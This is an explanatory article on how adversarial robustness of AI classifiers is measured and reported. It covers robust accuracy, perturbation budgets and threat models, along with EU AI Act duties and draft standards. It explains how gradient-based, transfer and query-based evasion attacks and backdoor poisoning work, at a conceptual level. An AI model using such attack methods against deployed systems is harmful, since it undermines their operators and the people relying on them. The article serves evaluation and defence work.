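# Reporting the adversarial robustness of AI systems: standards, accuracy under attack and the assessment of defences

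## What a robustness figure measures

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct outputs when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. Evaluators usually report it as a percentage, such as the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under attack. Unlike ordinary accuracy, this percentage depends on what the attacker may change and on how well the evaluator searched for damaging changes.

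### Adversarial examples

AlexNet is a neural network that takes the pixel values of a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took photographs that AlexNet labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a different label they had chosen. The altered photographs looked the same as the originals to a person, but AlexNet labelled every one printed in the paper "ostrich". On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the average distortion over 64 pictures was about 0.0065, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. They coined the term adversarial example for an input that somebody has altered on purpose, usually slightly, to make a model give a wrong output.

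The search uses the same calculus as training. During training, an algorithm computes the gradient, which shows how the model's error would respond to a small change in each weight, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient for each pixel, and adjusts the picture to increase the error. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the label that the network GoogLeNet gave a photograph with a single step of this kind. They moved every pixel value by 0.007, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. A shift of 0.007 corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image.

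One explanation for why such small changes can fool a network is that, over short distances, networks behave much like weighted sums. Suppose an image has 100,000 pixel values, each with a weight of plus or minus 0.01. If an attacker shifts every value by 0.007, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum grows by 100,000 × 0.01 × 0.007 = 7. If the shifts have random signs, most of them cancel, and the sum typically moves by about 0.02. This shows why a chosen change can succeed where random noise of the same size has almost no effect. Not everyone thinks the explanation is complete, and work on the causes continues, for example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

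The idea has more than one origin. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues used gradients to get malicious PDF files past malware detectors, independently of the work on AlexNet. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the field back to studies of spam filters in 2004.

All of these are evasion attacks, in which the attacker alters the inputs to a finished model. In a poisoning attack, the attacker inserts or alters training samples, so that the model is faulty before anyone uses it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates the two by the stage at which the attacker acts. Some attacks span both stages. In a backdoor attack, for example, the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later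 adds the same pattern to an input to trigger the error. Evasion is the main subject from here on. Evaluators measure resistance to it on a model with fixed weights, so a good result gives no assurance about the training data.

### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it gets right whatever permitted change the attacker makes. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard for image classifiers, use this definition. For a test set of n inputs it reads:

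robust accuracy = (1/n) × Σᵢ min over δ ∈ Δ of 1[ f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ ]

Here xᵢ is one test input, yᵢ is its correct label, and f is the model. δ is a change to the input, Δ is the set of all changes the attacker may make, and f(xᵢ + δ) is the label the model returns for the changed input. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if that label is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Its minimum over Δ is therefore 1 if the label is correct for every permitted change and 0 if at least one change makes it wrong. Adding up these minimums with Σ and dividing by n gives the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly under every permitted change. Setting δ to zero for every input gives clean accuracy.

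In the formula, Δ normally includes the option of changing nothing, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, and an input that the model already gets wrong counts as a failure without any attack. The formula takes the worst case for each input separately before averaging, so the attacker may use a different change on each one.

Δ should include only changes that leave the correct label the same. If the attacker could repaint a cat as a dog, "dog" would be the correct answer. For images, evaluators usually ensure this by letting the attacker change each pixel value by at most a small amount ε, the perturbation budget. In 2021, the leading RobustBench entry for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, had a clean accuracy of 92.23% and a robust accuracy of 66.56% at ε = 8/255. A larger ε can only lower the robust accuracy or leave it unchanged, so the figure cannot be interpreted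 without the budget. Evaluators also calculate the accuracy drop between the two figures, here 25.67 percentage points, and the attack's success rate.

Research papers often express the same idea with a loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) says that training should minimise the expected value, over the data, of max L(θ, x + δ, y). Here L is the loss, θ the model's weights, x the input and y the correct answer, and the maximum is taken over the permitted changes δ. The worst case is now a maximum instead of a minimum because a higher loss is a worse result. The loss suits training because it changes smoothly with the weights. However, it does not convert into a share of correct answers, so a reader given a robust loss still needs the robust accuracy.

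### Why an attack gives only an upper estimate

Nobody can evaluate the minimum in the formula by trying every change. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. With a budget of 8/255, each number can take up to 17 values, which allows up to 17³⁰⁷² pictures, a number nearly 3,800 digits long. Faster exact methods exist but do not scale to large models, and Croce and colleagues note that the problem is computationally hard even for networks with a single layer. Evaluators therefore run an attack, which searches a tiny part of Δ.

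Suppose a classifier labels 920 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an attack finds changes that make it mislabel 300 of those 920. The evaluator reports an accuracy under attack of 62%. Anyone can check the 300 failures, because the damaging changes are on file. For the other 620 images, the evaluator knows only that this attack, with its particular settings, found no damaging change. If another attack breaks 40 of them, the estimate falls to 58%. No later attack can raise the estimate again, provided that the model always gives the same answer to the same input and every change on file lies within Δ. Robust accuracy on these 1,000 images is therefore at most 58%, and a failed attack cannot show how much lower it is. Mądry and colleagues write: "We can never be certain that a given attack finds the 'most adversarial' example".

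How far the estimate exceeds the true value varies widely. The RobustBench entry above scored 66.58% under the leaderboard's standard set of attacks and 66.56% once its developers' own evaluation, which added a further attack, was included. At the other extreme, Vassilev and colleagues report that a single study circumvented 13 published defences, several years after researchers had begun to warn about weak testing. Agreement between attacks is reassuring only if they search in different ways. Two attacks that follow the same gradients will both fail if a defence makes the gradients useless, even though the model may still be wrong on many altered inputs. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call robustness a "negative goal" because the claim is that no attack works, but an evaluator can only report the attacks that failed. Mathematical proof can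 give a lower bound, the certified accuracy, but it is often well below the true value.

Biggio and Roli describe an attack with full knowledge of the model as giving an empirical upper bound on the loss of performance. This seems to reverse the direction of the bound, but they are comparing attackers with different levels of knowledge. An attacker who knows everything about a system can do at least as much damage as one who knows less, if both use their knowledge well. The comparison doesn't cover an equally well-informed attacker with a better search method, who could do more damage and show that a reported robust accuracy is too high.

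Ordinary accuracy is measured on test inputs that are not chosen in response to the model, so its only uncertainty is sampling error. With 10,000 test images and a measured accuracy of 92%, the 95% margin of error is about half a percentage point either way, and it shrinks as the test set grows. Robust accuracy has the same sampling error, but it can also be overestimated because the attack misses some adversarial examples. Adding test images does not reduce this second error, but using a stronger attack does.

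Random trials are no substitute for the search because they can miss a failure that an attacker could steer towards. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random conditions. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, so the system will almost certainly pass them all.

### Noise, faults and changed conditions

Robustness also describes how a model behaves when nobody is attacking it, such as when a sensor is noisy, a component fails, or the images in use differ from those in training. The natural measure here is an average. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) introduced a widely used test set with 75 corruptions of ordinary photographs, covering 15 types at five levels of severity each. It defines corruption robustness as the probability of a correct label, averaged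 over the corruptions as they might occur in the world. In the formula above, an average over Δ replaces the minimum. Evaluators can estimate this average by sampling, as they do for clean accuracy.

A model can withstand random noise and still fail under adversarial changes. Szegedy and colleagues compared the two on a small network for handwritten digits. Adversarial changes with an average size of 0.058 produced an error on every digit in the set. Random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, produced no errors, and noise of size 0.3 produced errors on 5% of the digits. In another example, the classification was still right 51% of the time under noise so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits. A supplier who tested the small network only with noise could have accurately reported near-perfect robustness, even though any competent attacker could defeat the model on every input.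 Inferring robustness to noise from adversarial robustness is somewhat safer, because a model that withstands every change within a budget also withstands random noise within that budget. But fog, a tilted camera or a broken sensor will usually cause changes outside it.

Documents written for assessors often put robustness to attacks and robustness to other disturbances under one heading. According to *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025), ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, an international technical report on neural networks, describes robustness as keeping up performance "under any circumstances". *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for people who assess AI applications, groups adversarial examples with image distortion, sensor failure and typing errors. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) likewise treats data drift, attacks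 and component malfunctions as a single requirement. There is some reason for this grouping, since the catalogue regards adversarial examples as signs of weaknesses in the model that matter even without an attacker. Many research papers, by contrast, wrote "robustness" when they meant only adversarial robustness, as *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018) observed.

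According to *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act covers errors and faults, while Article 15(5) covers adversarial and poisoning attacks as a matter of cybersecurity. The draft European standards listed in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) also have separate titles for robustness and cybersecurity. A file headed "robustness" may therefore contain no attack result, and a reader who needs one should look for a named attack and a budget.

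### Who uses the figures

Developers use robustness figures to choose between models. Biggio and Roli illustrate the choice with two hypothetical classifiers. One is more accurate on unaltered data, but its accuracy falls faster as the permitted change to the data grows, and beyond a certain point it is less accurate than the other. A developer who expects attacks may therefore prefer the classifier with the lower accuracy on unaltered data. How to test a model also depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Carlini and colleagues point out that a spam filter whose attackers cannot access the model calls for a different evaluation from a self-driving car whose makers want to know the worst that could happen.

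Buyers mostly see what the supplier chooses or has to disclose. For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires the instructions for use to describe robustness and cybersecurity, including their limitations. The buyer has to decide whether the attacker assumed in the tests resembles anyone likely to attack the system in its new setting, and whether the remaining failures are tolerable there.

An auditor has to decide whether the evidence supports a robustness claim, and sometimes whether the claim is needed at all. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) presents a method for building safety arguments and applies it to a system that detects railway tracks. The system's developers may argue that attacks are not relevant to its use, but a team with expertise in safety, AI and the field of application has to approve the argument. If robust accuracy is then left out, someone has approved the omission,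 and the auditor can examine the reasons.

Regulators, finally, must judge whether a system reaches the "appropriate level" of robustness that the Act requires before it can go on the European market. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a compliance checklist with a question for providers about which numerical threshold this level corresponds to. Tamponi and colleagues find that the Act sets no metrics or acceptability thresholds, so for now providers have to propose and defend a figure.

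## What the standards and the EU AI Act ask for

The EU AI Act does not specify what an "appropriate level" of robustness is, and standards bodies are writing documents that may help providers decide. The European documents on attacks were still drafts at the start of December 2026, so citations should give their number, date and stage.

### Duties under the AI Act

The main duty is in the first paragraph of Article 15 (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*), which requires high-risk systems to "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. High-risk systems fall into two groups. The first is systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement. The second is AI that serves as a safety component in products covered by the EU laws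 listed in Annex I, such as toys and medical devices.

Paragraph 4 covers errors and faults, and paragraph 5 covers attacks. In activeMind.legal's copy of the text, paragraph 5 requires systems to withstand "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

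A research paper that uses "robustness" to mean only resistance to attacks is therefore evidence about what the Act calls cybersecurity. Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, conclude that both legal terms require resilience against disruptions of performance. The terms then differ mainly in what causes the disruption. Nolte and colleagues also find shortcomings in the provisions and try to align the legal and technical terms more closely, so that people who write standards and benchmarks can use them.

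Paragraph 5 requires providers to take measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks, and robust accuracy is mainly evidence of prevention. If a classifier mislabels most altered images but a separate component recognises them and passes them to a person, the provider could argue that the whole system meets the requirement despite the classifier's low robust accuracy. High robust accuracy does not show how the provider would detect an attack or respond to one.

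The paragraph also leaves unclear who counts as an "unauthorised third party". The term clearly covers a burglar who wears a patterned shirt to fool a camera, but it may not cover a job applicant who rewords a CV to mislead a screening system, because the applicant has permission to submit it. A provider who tests only against attacks by unauthorised outsiders should explain why ordinary users pose no similar risk.

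Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methodologies, in cooperation with bodies such as metrology authorities. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, these are for measuring "accuracy and robustness" and "any other relevant performance metrics". The paragraph does not mention cybersecurity, so if "robustness" has the same narrow meaning as in paragraph 4, a benchmark for adversarial attacks fits only under the other metrics. The duty is light, since the Commission must only "encourage" benchmarks "as appropriate" and the paragraph puts no obligation on providers.

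Buyers depend on Article 13, which covers the instructions for use. These must state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider tested the system, and any known circumstances that could affect that level. They must also declare the accuracy metrics, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 15*. Neither Article 13 nor Article 15 expressly requires metrics for robustness and cybersecurity, so a provider might try to describe resistance to attack in words alone. However, Annex IV requires the technical documentation, which providers prepare for authorities and assessors, to include robustness metrics and signed, dated test reports. A buyer who receives only a description can therefore reasonably ask for the figures behind it.

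### Dates and the effect of a harmonised standard

None of these duties applies yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amends the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems under Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to systems under Annex I. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains that the delay was meant to allow time for the standards. Systems already in service on those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although it is unclear how this applies to public authorities.

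Some products may never face Article 15 in full. Section A of Annex I includes toys, radio equipment and medical devices. For safety components in these products, the Commission may limit Articles 9 to 15 where sector law gives equal or better protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases. Section B includes motor vehicles, civil aviation, rail systems and, since the amendment, machinery. AI requirements for these products have to come mainly through the sector's own legislation, so any duty to test a self-driving car or a railway-track detector against attacks would come mainly from vehicle or rail law.

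Standards can shift the burden of proof from providers to authorities. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, after reviewing whether its content reflects the law. According to the Commission, a system that complies with one has a "presumption of conformity" with the law, so authorities that doubt its conformity have to disprove it. An annex maps the standard's clauses to the articles of the Act. Without a cited standard, a provider can still comply, but it has to make the full case for conformity itself.

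The first standard the Commission cited for the AI Act was EN 18286, on quality management. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2 December 2026) reports that it gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, on quality management systems. The presumption a provider gains by following EN 18286 does not cover resistance to attack.

The history of EN 18286 gives a rough idea of how long this process takes. In October 2025, the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC expected to open the enquiry, in which national members vote and comment, within weeks. The draft failed the vote and drew 1,288 comments, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), but it appears among the published standards in a July list, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). The path from enquiry to citation took about a year. If a robustness standard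 takes as long, its enquiry has to open by about the end of 2026 for the Commission to cite it before the first high-risk duties apply.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes a small drafting group for six of the most delayed drafts and a target of the last quarter of 2026. It also allows a draft that passes its enquiry to skip the formal vote, in which case the committee deals with the enquiry comments in the next version. The first edition of a standard may therefore contain faults that members have already pointed out, and a provider who relies on it should expect a revision.

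### The robustness draft and the cybersecurity draft

The Commission requested separate specifications for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Within JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, one working group handles robustness and another cybersecurity. Adversarial attacks are relevant to both groups, because the international standards on robustness include them while the Act puts them under cybersecurity.

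The robustness draft is easy to confuse with other documents. In February 2026 ETUC described prEN 18229-2 as the draft on accuracy and robustness ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). By July, Portail Qualité listed it as a draft on transparency, and StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives it the same title. DIN, the German standards body, opened a project for a separate Part 5 on robustness on 4 August 2026, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* record. A parallel DIN record shows a Part 4 on accuracy from the same day.

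Some catalogues still mix up the two versions. DIN sells prEN 18229-2 under the title "Accuracy and robustness", with an abstract about transparency. The Serbian catalogue entry in ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025) also has the old title. A reference to prEN 18229-2 from early 2026 probably means the text on accuracy and robustness, while a later one may mean the text on transparency. DIN lists a planned number for Part 5 but no draft to order, so a provider who claims to follow "the European robustness standard" should say which text they mean and give its date.

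The cybersecurity draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, is further along. It went to enquiry on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the due date in its catalogue entry. The entry gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date. The free sample of the draft includes the table of contents, the introduction, the scope and many of the definitions. The scope repeats the list of attacks in Article 15(5) almost word for word. It also says that the document provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately meets its goal.

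Two of the draft's principles limit what a provider has to show. One is that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks, so the measures don't guarantee protection against every attack. The other allows a provider to replace a technique that is "not reasonably attainable" with an alternative, if it justifies the choice in the technical documentation. This flexibility makes sense because methods that work for small images may have no equivalent for other kinds of data. But two providers could follow the same standard and present quite different evidence, so an assessor would have to read the justifications as well as the results.

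The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a small perturbation, compared with a typical or expected input, that results in "significantly different and unwanted behaviour". This is slightly wider than the usual research definition, because the definition itself does not require the change to be deliberate. A note adds that attackers craft or select such inputs. Selection matters for testing because an attacker can search through ordinary photographs for one that the model gets wrong, without altering any pixels, and a test with a perturbation budget would not detect this weakness.

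The clause most relevant to someone who reports robustness figures is "Adversarial testing". Its headings are general requirements, identification of relevant adversarial attacks, test design and execution, and attacker knowledge assumptions. Separate headings cover acceptance criteria for cybersecurity tests and the documentation of tests and of the instructions for use. The headings correspond to information a reader needs to interpret a robust accuracy, such as what the attacker knows and which attacks the evaluator ran, but they don't show whether the acceptance criteria contain any numbers. The clause on adversarial testing runs from page 37 to page 38, which leaves little room for detailed settings for each type of data and attack.

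The draft contains no normative references (documents that a user must apply in order to comply), so it does not require anyone to follow the international methods for measuring robustness. It also excludes the security of the surrounding computers and networks, because other standards cover it.

### The drop-and-threshold rule in ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3

ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, a Draft International Standard (DIS) on statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks, describes measurement much more fully. The text that ISO (2025) circulated for comment is dated 8 December 2025. ETUC gave 27 April 2026 as the end of the ballot, and ISO's catalogue later showed that voting had closed. The final wording may differ, and under the notice on its cover, nobody may refer to the draft as an International Standard. Its internal cross-references don't match the clause numbers in the online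 copy, so it is safer to cite clauses by title.

Even a final version would not by itself give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The Commission prefers to build on international standards but requests new ones where the international text does not fit the law. It requested a new standard for quality management because it considered the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 too different from those of the Act.

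The draft covers the whole life of a system. At the start, the provider specifies the conditions of use, the disturbances the system should withstand and the metrics for robustness, and sets thresholds and justifies them in writing. During validation, evaluators measure the effect of each disturbance separately where possible and also test meaningful combinations. If engineers later move the network to lower-precision hardware, they should check that it still meets the thresholds. Once the system is in use, its operators must regularly collect fresh data and test against the same thresholds, more often where the risk is higher.

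The clause "Robustness assessment based on performance drops" contains the rule that is easiest to apply. The evaluator measures performance under expected conditions, repeats the same procedure under unexpected conditions, and subtracts the second result from the first. The system counts as robust in that respect if

performance under expected conditions − performance under unexpected conditions < threshold

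For a classifier under attack, the two terms on the left are clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, so their difference is the drop in accuracy. The draft gives no values for the threshold, which the evaluator must set before the assessment, based on the task, the use case, existing knowledge and good practice.

Fixing the threshold beforehand prevents a provider from measuring a drop of 18 points and then declaring that 20 was acceptable. However, a provider who sets no threshold at the start may still set one during design and development, after measuring a baseline. It may also adjust the risks and the description of the conditions of use at that stage. An auditor should therefore ask for the dated document that contains the threshold and compare its date with those of the first attack results.

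The rule is harder to apply to attacks. An attack gives only an upper estimate of robust accuracy, so the measured drop is a lower estimate of the true drop. The weaker the attack, the smaller the measured drop and the more easily the system passes. Noise does not raise the same problem, because any competent evaluator who adds the same kind and amount should get about the same average. With attacks, the result depends on how hard the evaluator tried, and the rule does not set a minimum effort. A pass is informative only if the evaluator also shows that the attack was strong.

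Taken literally, the drop rule also cannot cover adversarial examples. Under the rule, the decision depends on the difference between performance on in-domain data and performance on out-of-domain data. The draft distinguishes between in-domain robustness, which concerns unusual conditions within a system's intended use, and out-of-domain robustness, which concerns inputs from outside it. For a speech recogniser intended for the German of Germany, one of the draft's examples, background noise is an in-domain condition and Austrian German is out-of-domain. The draft states that "in-domain robustness includes adversarial robustness", so ordinary and adversarial inputs would both be in-domain.

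The drafters probably did not intend this. The same clause gives adversarial testing as an example of how to measure a drop, and elsewhere it uses the broader terms "expected" and "unexpected" conditions. An evaluator can reasonably follow the broader reading but should state this in the report. Otherwise, an assessor who reads the text strictly could reject the result on the grounds that the evaluator used the wrong procedure.

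Another clause, "Targeted assessment of the system's response to a perturbation", fits the in-domain category better, and the draft recommends its approach especially for in-domain properties. The evaluator applies a defined change to each test input, calculates the percentage of tests that fail, and compares it with a threshold fixed in advance. The examples for text include swapping neighbouring characters at random and adding random web addresses to see whether the output changes. An attacker would choose which characters to change rather than swap them at random, so a low failure rate on these tests is weak evidence that a system can withstand attacks.

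The failure rate also depends on what the evaluator counts as a failure. The draft defines stability as keeping the same output when the input changes, so a test of stability doesn't need correct labels. A model that gives the same wrong answer before and after the change would pass. Under robust accuracy, that input would be a failure even before the change. An evaluator who uses this clause for attacks should say whether "pass" means an unchanged answer or a correct one.

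### What the ISO draft contains on adversarial attacks

The clause "Measuring adversarial robustness" has two sentences. According to the first, evaluators can compute the misclassification rate of inputs under "a fixed maximum input perturbation". The second names methods for creating the altered inputs, including the Fast Gradient Sign Method, the single-step method that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, and Projected Gradient Descent, which takes many smaller steps and keeps the result within the permitted change. It also names "Mechanistic Interpretability techniques of trace variation analysis", without explaining them. Researchers normally use mechanistic interpretability to study how a network works internally, so it is unclear which attack the drafters had in mind.

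Both sentences use the word "can". In ISO standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility. The clause therefore doesn't require anyone to use a particular attack, or even to measure adversarial robustness in this way. It does include one essential element, the fixed limit on the change, but it doesn't specify how to measure the size of a change or how large the limit should be. It also doesn't specify the number of steps or repetitions, what the attacker knows, or whether the evaluator has to design an attack against the particular defence in use. Two laboratories could follow the clause correctly on the same model and report very different results.

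The misclassification rate also differs from the drop. It normally includes inputs that the model gets wrong without any attack, whereas the drop subtracts them. In the earlier example with 1,000 images, the misclassification rate under attack is 38% and the drop is 30 percentage points. The provider has to name the quantity when it sets a threshold, because a threshold for "the adversarial result" would be ambiguous.

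The draft's general rules on data partly make up for the brevity of this clause. Evaluators must document and justify how they acquired the test data, including "any tool, algorithm or other automated process" that selected, generated or transformed it. An attack is an algorithm that transforms test data, so an assessor can reasonably demand its name and a description. It is less clear whether the description must include every setting. The draft also requires written definitions of the intended conditions of use and of the property under test. These rules set a useful minimum, but they do not standardise reporting enough to make two results comparable.

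Other methods in the draft need care when used as evidence about attacks. One clause covers the estimated probability that a model violates a robustness property, which must stay below a critical level set in advance. Even if that probability is small under random sampling, an attacker may still be able to find inputs that violate the property. The same clause describes Shannon entropy, which measures how uncertain the model's outputs are, and treats low entropy as a sign of robustness. But low entropy can be misleading because models can be confident about adversarial examples. When Goodfellow and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda, the model labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

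The draft advises evaluators to use two further approaches only to compare models. One estimates the smallest change that would alter a network's decision, and the other measures the curvature of the network's outputs. A supplier's statement that a model has a "high robustness score" of either kind therefore means little without scores for other models on the same data.

### Numbers, procedures and lists of methods

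The documents differ in how much they prescribe. ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 is a 2021 technical report that provides background on existing methods. Nobody can pass or fail it, so a claim of "compliance" with it would mean little. CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1:2023* records its adoption in Europe without changes. ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers formal methods, which can prove that no input change within a given limit alters an output. IEEE 3129-2023 applies only to image recognition services, but it deals directly with testing them under image corruption and adversarial attacks.

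| Document | Stage | What it provides for testing against attacks |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | Law; high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 | Duties to protect the system and inform users; no number or test procedure |
| prEN 18229-5 | Project recorded in August 2026 | DIN lists no draft text |
| prEN 18282 | Sent to enquiry in May 2026 | Clauses on attack selection, test design, attacker knowledge and acceptance criteria |
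| ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 | Draft of December 2025; ballot closed | A procedure with a threshold that the evaluator chooses; a short list of attacks |
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | Published in 2021 | Background on existing methods |
| IEEE 3129-2023 | Published in 2023 | Tests for image recognition services |

A provider can reasonably start from existing results when choosing a threshold for the drop rule, as the ISO draft suggests, but whether a model meets the threshold depends heavily on the other test conditions. If a provider had allowed a drop of only 10 points at a budget of 8/255, the leading RobustBench model of 2021 would have failed, because its accuracy dropped by 25.67 points. With a small enough budget, even a model with no defence would easily meet the same threshold. An assessor should therefore treat a threshold as complete only if the provider fixed the budget and the attack together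 with it.

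## Defining the attacker and the test conditions

Before running any attack, the evaluator has to define a threat model, a stated set of assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and can change. The threat model makes a robustness claim testable. If a supplier claims that a model withstands changes up to a certain size, someone who breaks it with larger changes has learned something about the model but has not refuted the claim.

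### Goal, capability and knowledge

The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues divides attackers' goals into three types: availability breakdown, which stops other people from using the system; integrity violation, which makes the system produce wrong outputs; and privacy compromise, which extracts information about the training data or the model. For generative systems, *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* (Vassilev, 2025) adds misuse, which means getting around the owner's restrictions. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (2025), a specification from the European standards body ETSI, has a simpler scheme, in which attackers try to make a model do, learn or reveal the wrong things. Evasion is an integrity violation in the first scheme and falls under "do" in the second.

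A robustness report needs to state the attacker's goal more specifically than "integrity violation". An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular one. Sometimes the attacker wants errors in only one direction. Malware writers, for example, want a detector to classify a malicious file as harmless, and have little reason to want the reverse.

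In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) show how average accuracy can hide a successful attack. They attacked models that decide whether a bubble on a US ballot is blank or filled. Several robust accuracies were almost exactly 50% on a test set with equal numbers of blank and filled bubbles. They explain that a model often misreads every blank bubble as filled while reading the filled ones correctly. A robust accuracy of 50% can therefore mean complete success for an attacker who wants to add votes to blank ballots.

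Vassilev and colleagues list six attacker capabilities. Four are control over the training data, the model's parameters, the source code and the inputs to the finished model. The fifth is query access, which lets the attacker submit inputs and see the answers. The sixth, "label limit", is whether the attacker can choose the labels of training samples. An evasion attacker needs control over the inputs and may also need query access, depending on how much they know.

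A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its training data, architecture and settings, and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights.

A report that calls an attack "black-box" should also give the number of queries and say what the system returns, because both vary. Some systems return a confidence score with each answer, which shows the attacker whether a small change helped. Others return only the label, so the attacker learns less from each query. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, whereas Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that attacks with more than 100,000 were not unusual.

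An attacker can also use transfer to create adversarial examples without querying the target. They train or download a substitute model, use their full knowledge of it to compute the examples, and then try these on the target. This often works because different models tend to make similar mistakes.

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 271 practitioners about what outsiders could access in their systems. Only 4.1% reported access that would allow white-box evasion, compared with 34.6% when the attacker did not need the model itself. About 37% allowed no queries, and about 16% allowed unlimited queries. An attack that needs 1,000 queries would be possible against roughly 24% of the systems.

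White-box tests are still useful despite these figures. The survey covered only access that companies knowingly give, so it leaves out leaks and insiders. A supplier who has the model can run both kinds of test and report the white-box result as the worst case.

### How to write a budget

For images, the budget is usually a limit on a distance between the original and the altered input. Let δᵢ be the change to the i-th number in the input. The two most common distances are:

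L∞ distance = max |δᵢ|

L2 distance = √(Σ δᵢ²)

The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single number. The L2 distance combines all the changes into one total. A complete budget also requires every value in the altered image to stay between 0 and 1, so that the image is valid. Some budgets combine several limits. *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026), for example, sets a separate maximum for each value and also limits the average absolute change to 4/255.

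An ordinary digital image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers divide by 255. An L∞ budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, therefore lets the attacker change each value by up to eight steps. If a pixel has red 120, green 64 and blue 3, the attacker can set red anywhere from 112 to 128 and green from 56 to 72, but blue only from 0 to 11, because values can't go below zero. This gives 17 × 17 × 12 = 3,468 possible colours for the pixel.

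If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows the attacker to change every value by up to 8/255. A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 values, so changing all of them by the full amount gives an L2 distance of √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. Turning a single pixel from black to white changes three values by 1 each, which gives almost the same L2 distance, √3 or about 1.73. An L2 budget of 1.74 therefore allows either change, while the L∞ budget allows only the faint change across the whole image.

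Similar numbers can describe very different attackers. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) tested a defence with an L2 budget of 64/255 and an L∞ budget of 8/255. The defence held up better under L2, which the paper attributes to the attacker being weaker. An L2 distance of 64/255 spread evenly over a 32×32 image changes each value by only about 1.2/255, and by less on a larger image. To compare budgets, a reader needs the type of distance, the scale of the values and, for L2, the size of the image.

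A small distance also doesn't guarantee that people won't notice the change. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) compared changes at 8/255 with ordinary image edits, using a score that estimates how different two pictures look. The attack scored 0.067, cropping two pixels and resizing scored 0.074, and saving the picture again as a high-quality JPEG scored 0.006. Some of the attacked images looked different on close inspection. The crop was about as noticeable as the attack, but it can change individual pixel values by far more than 8/255 by shifting a sharp edge.

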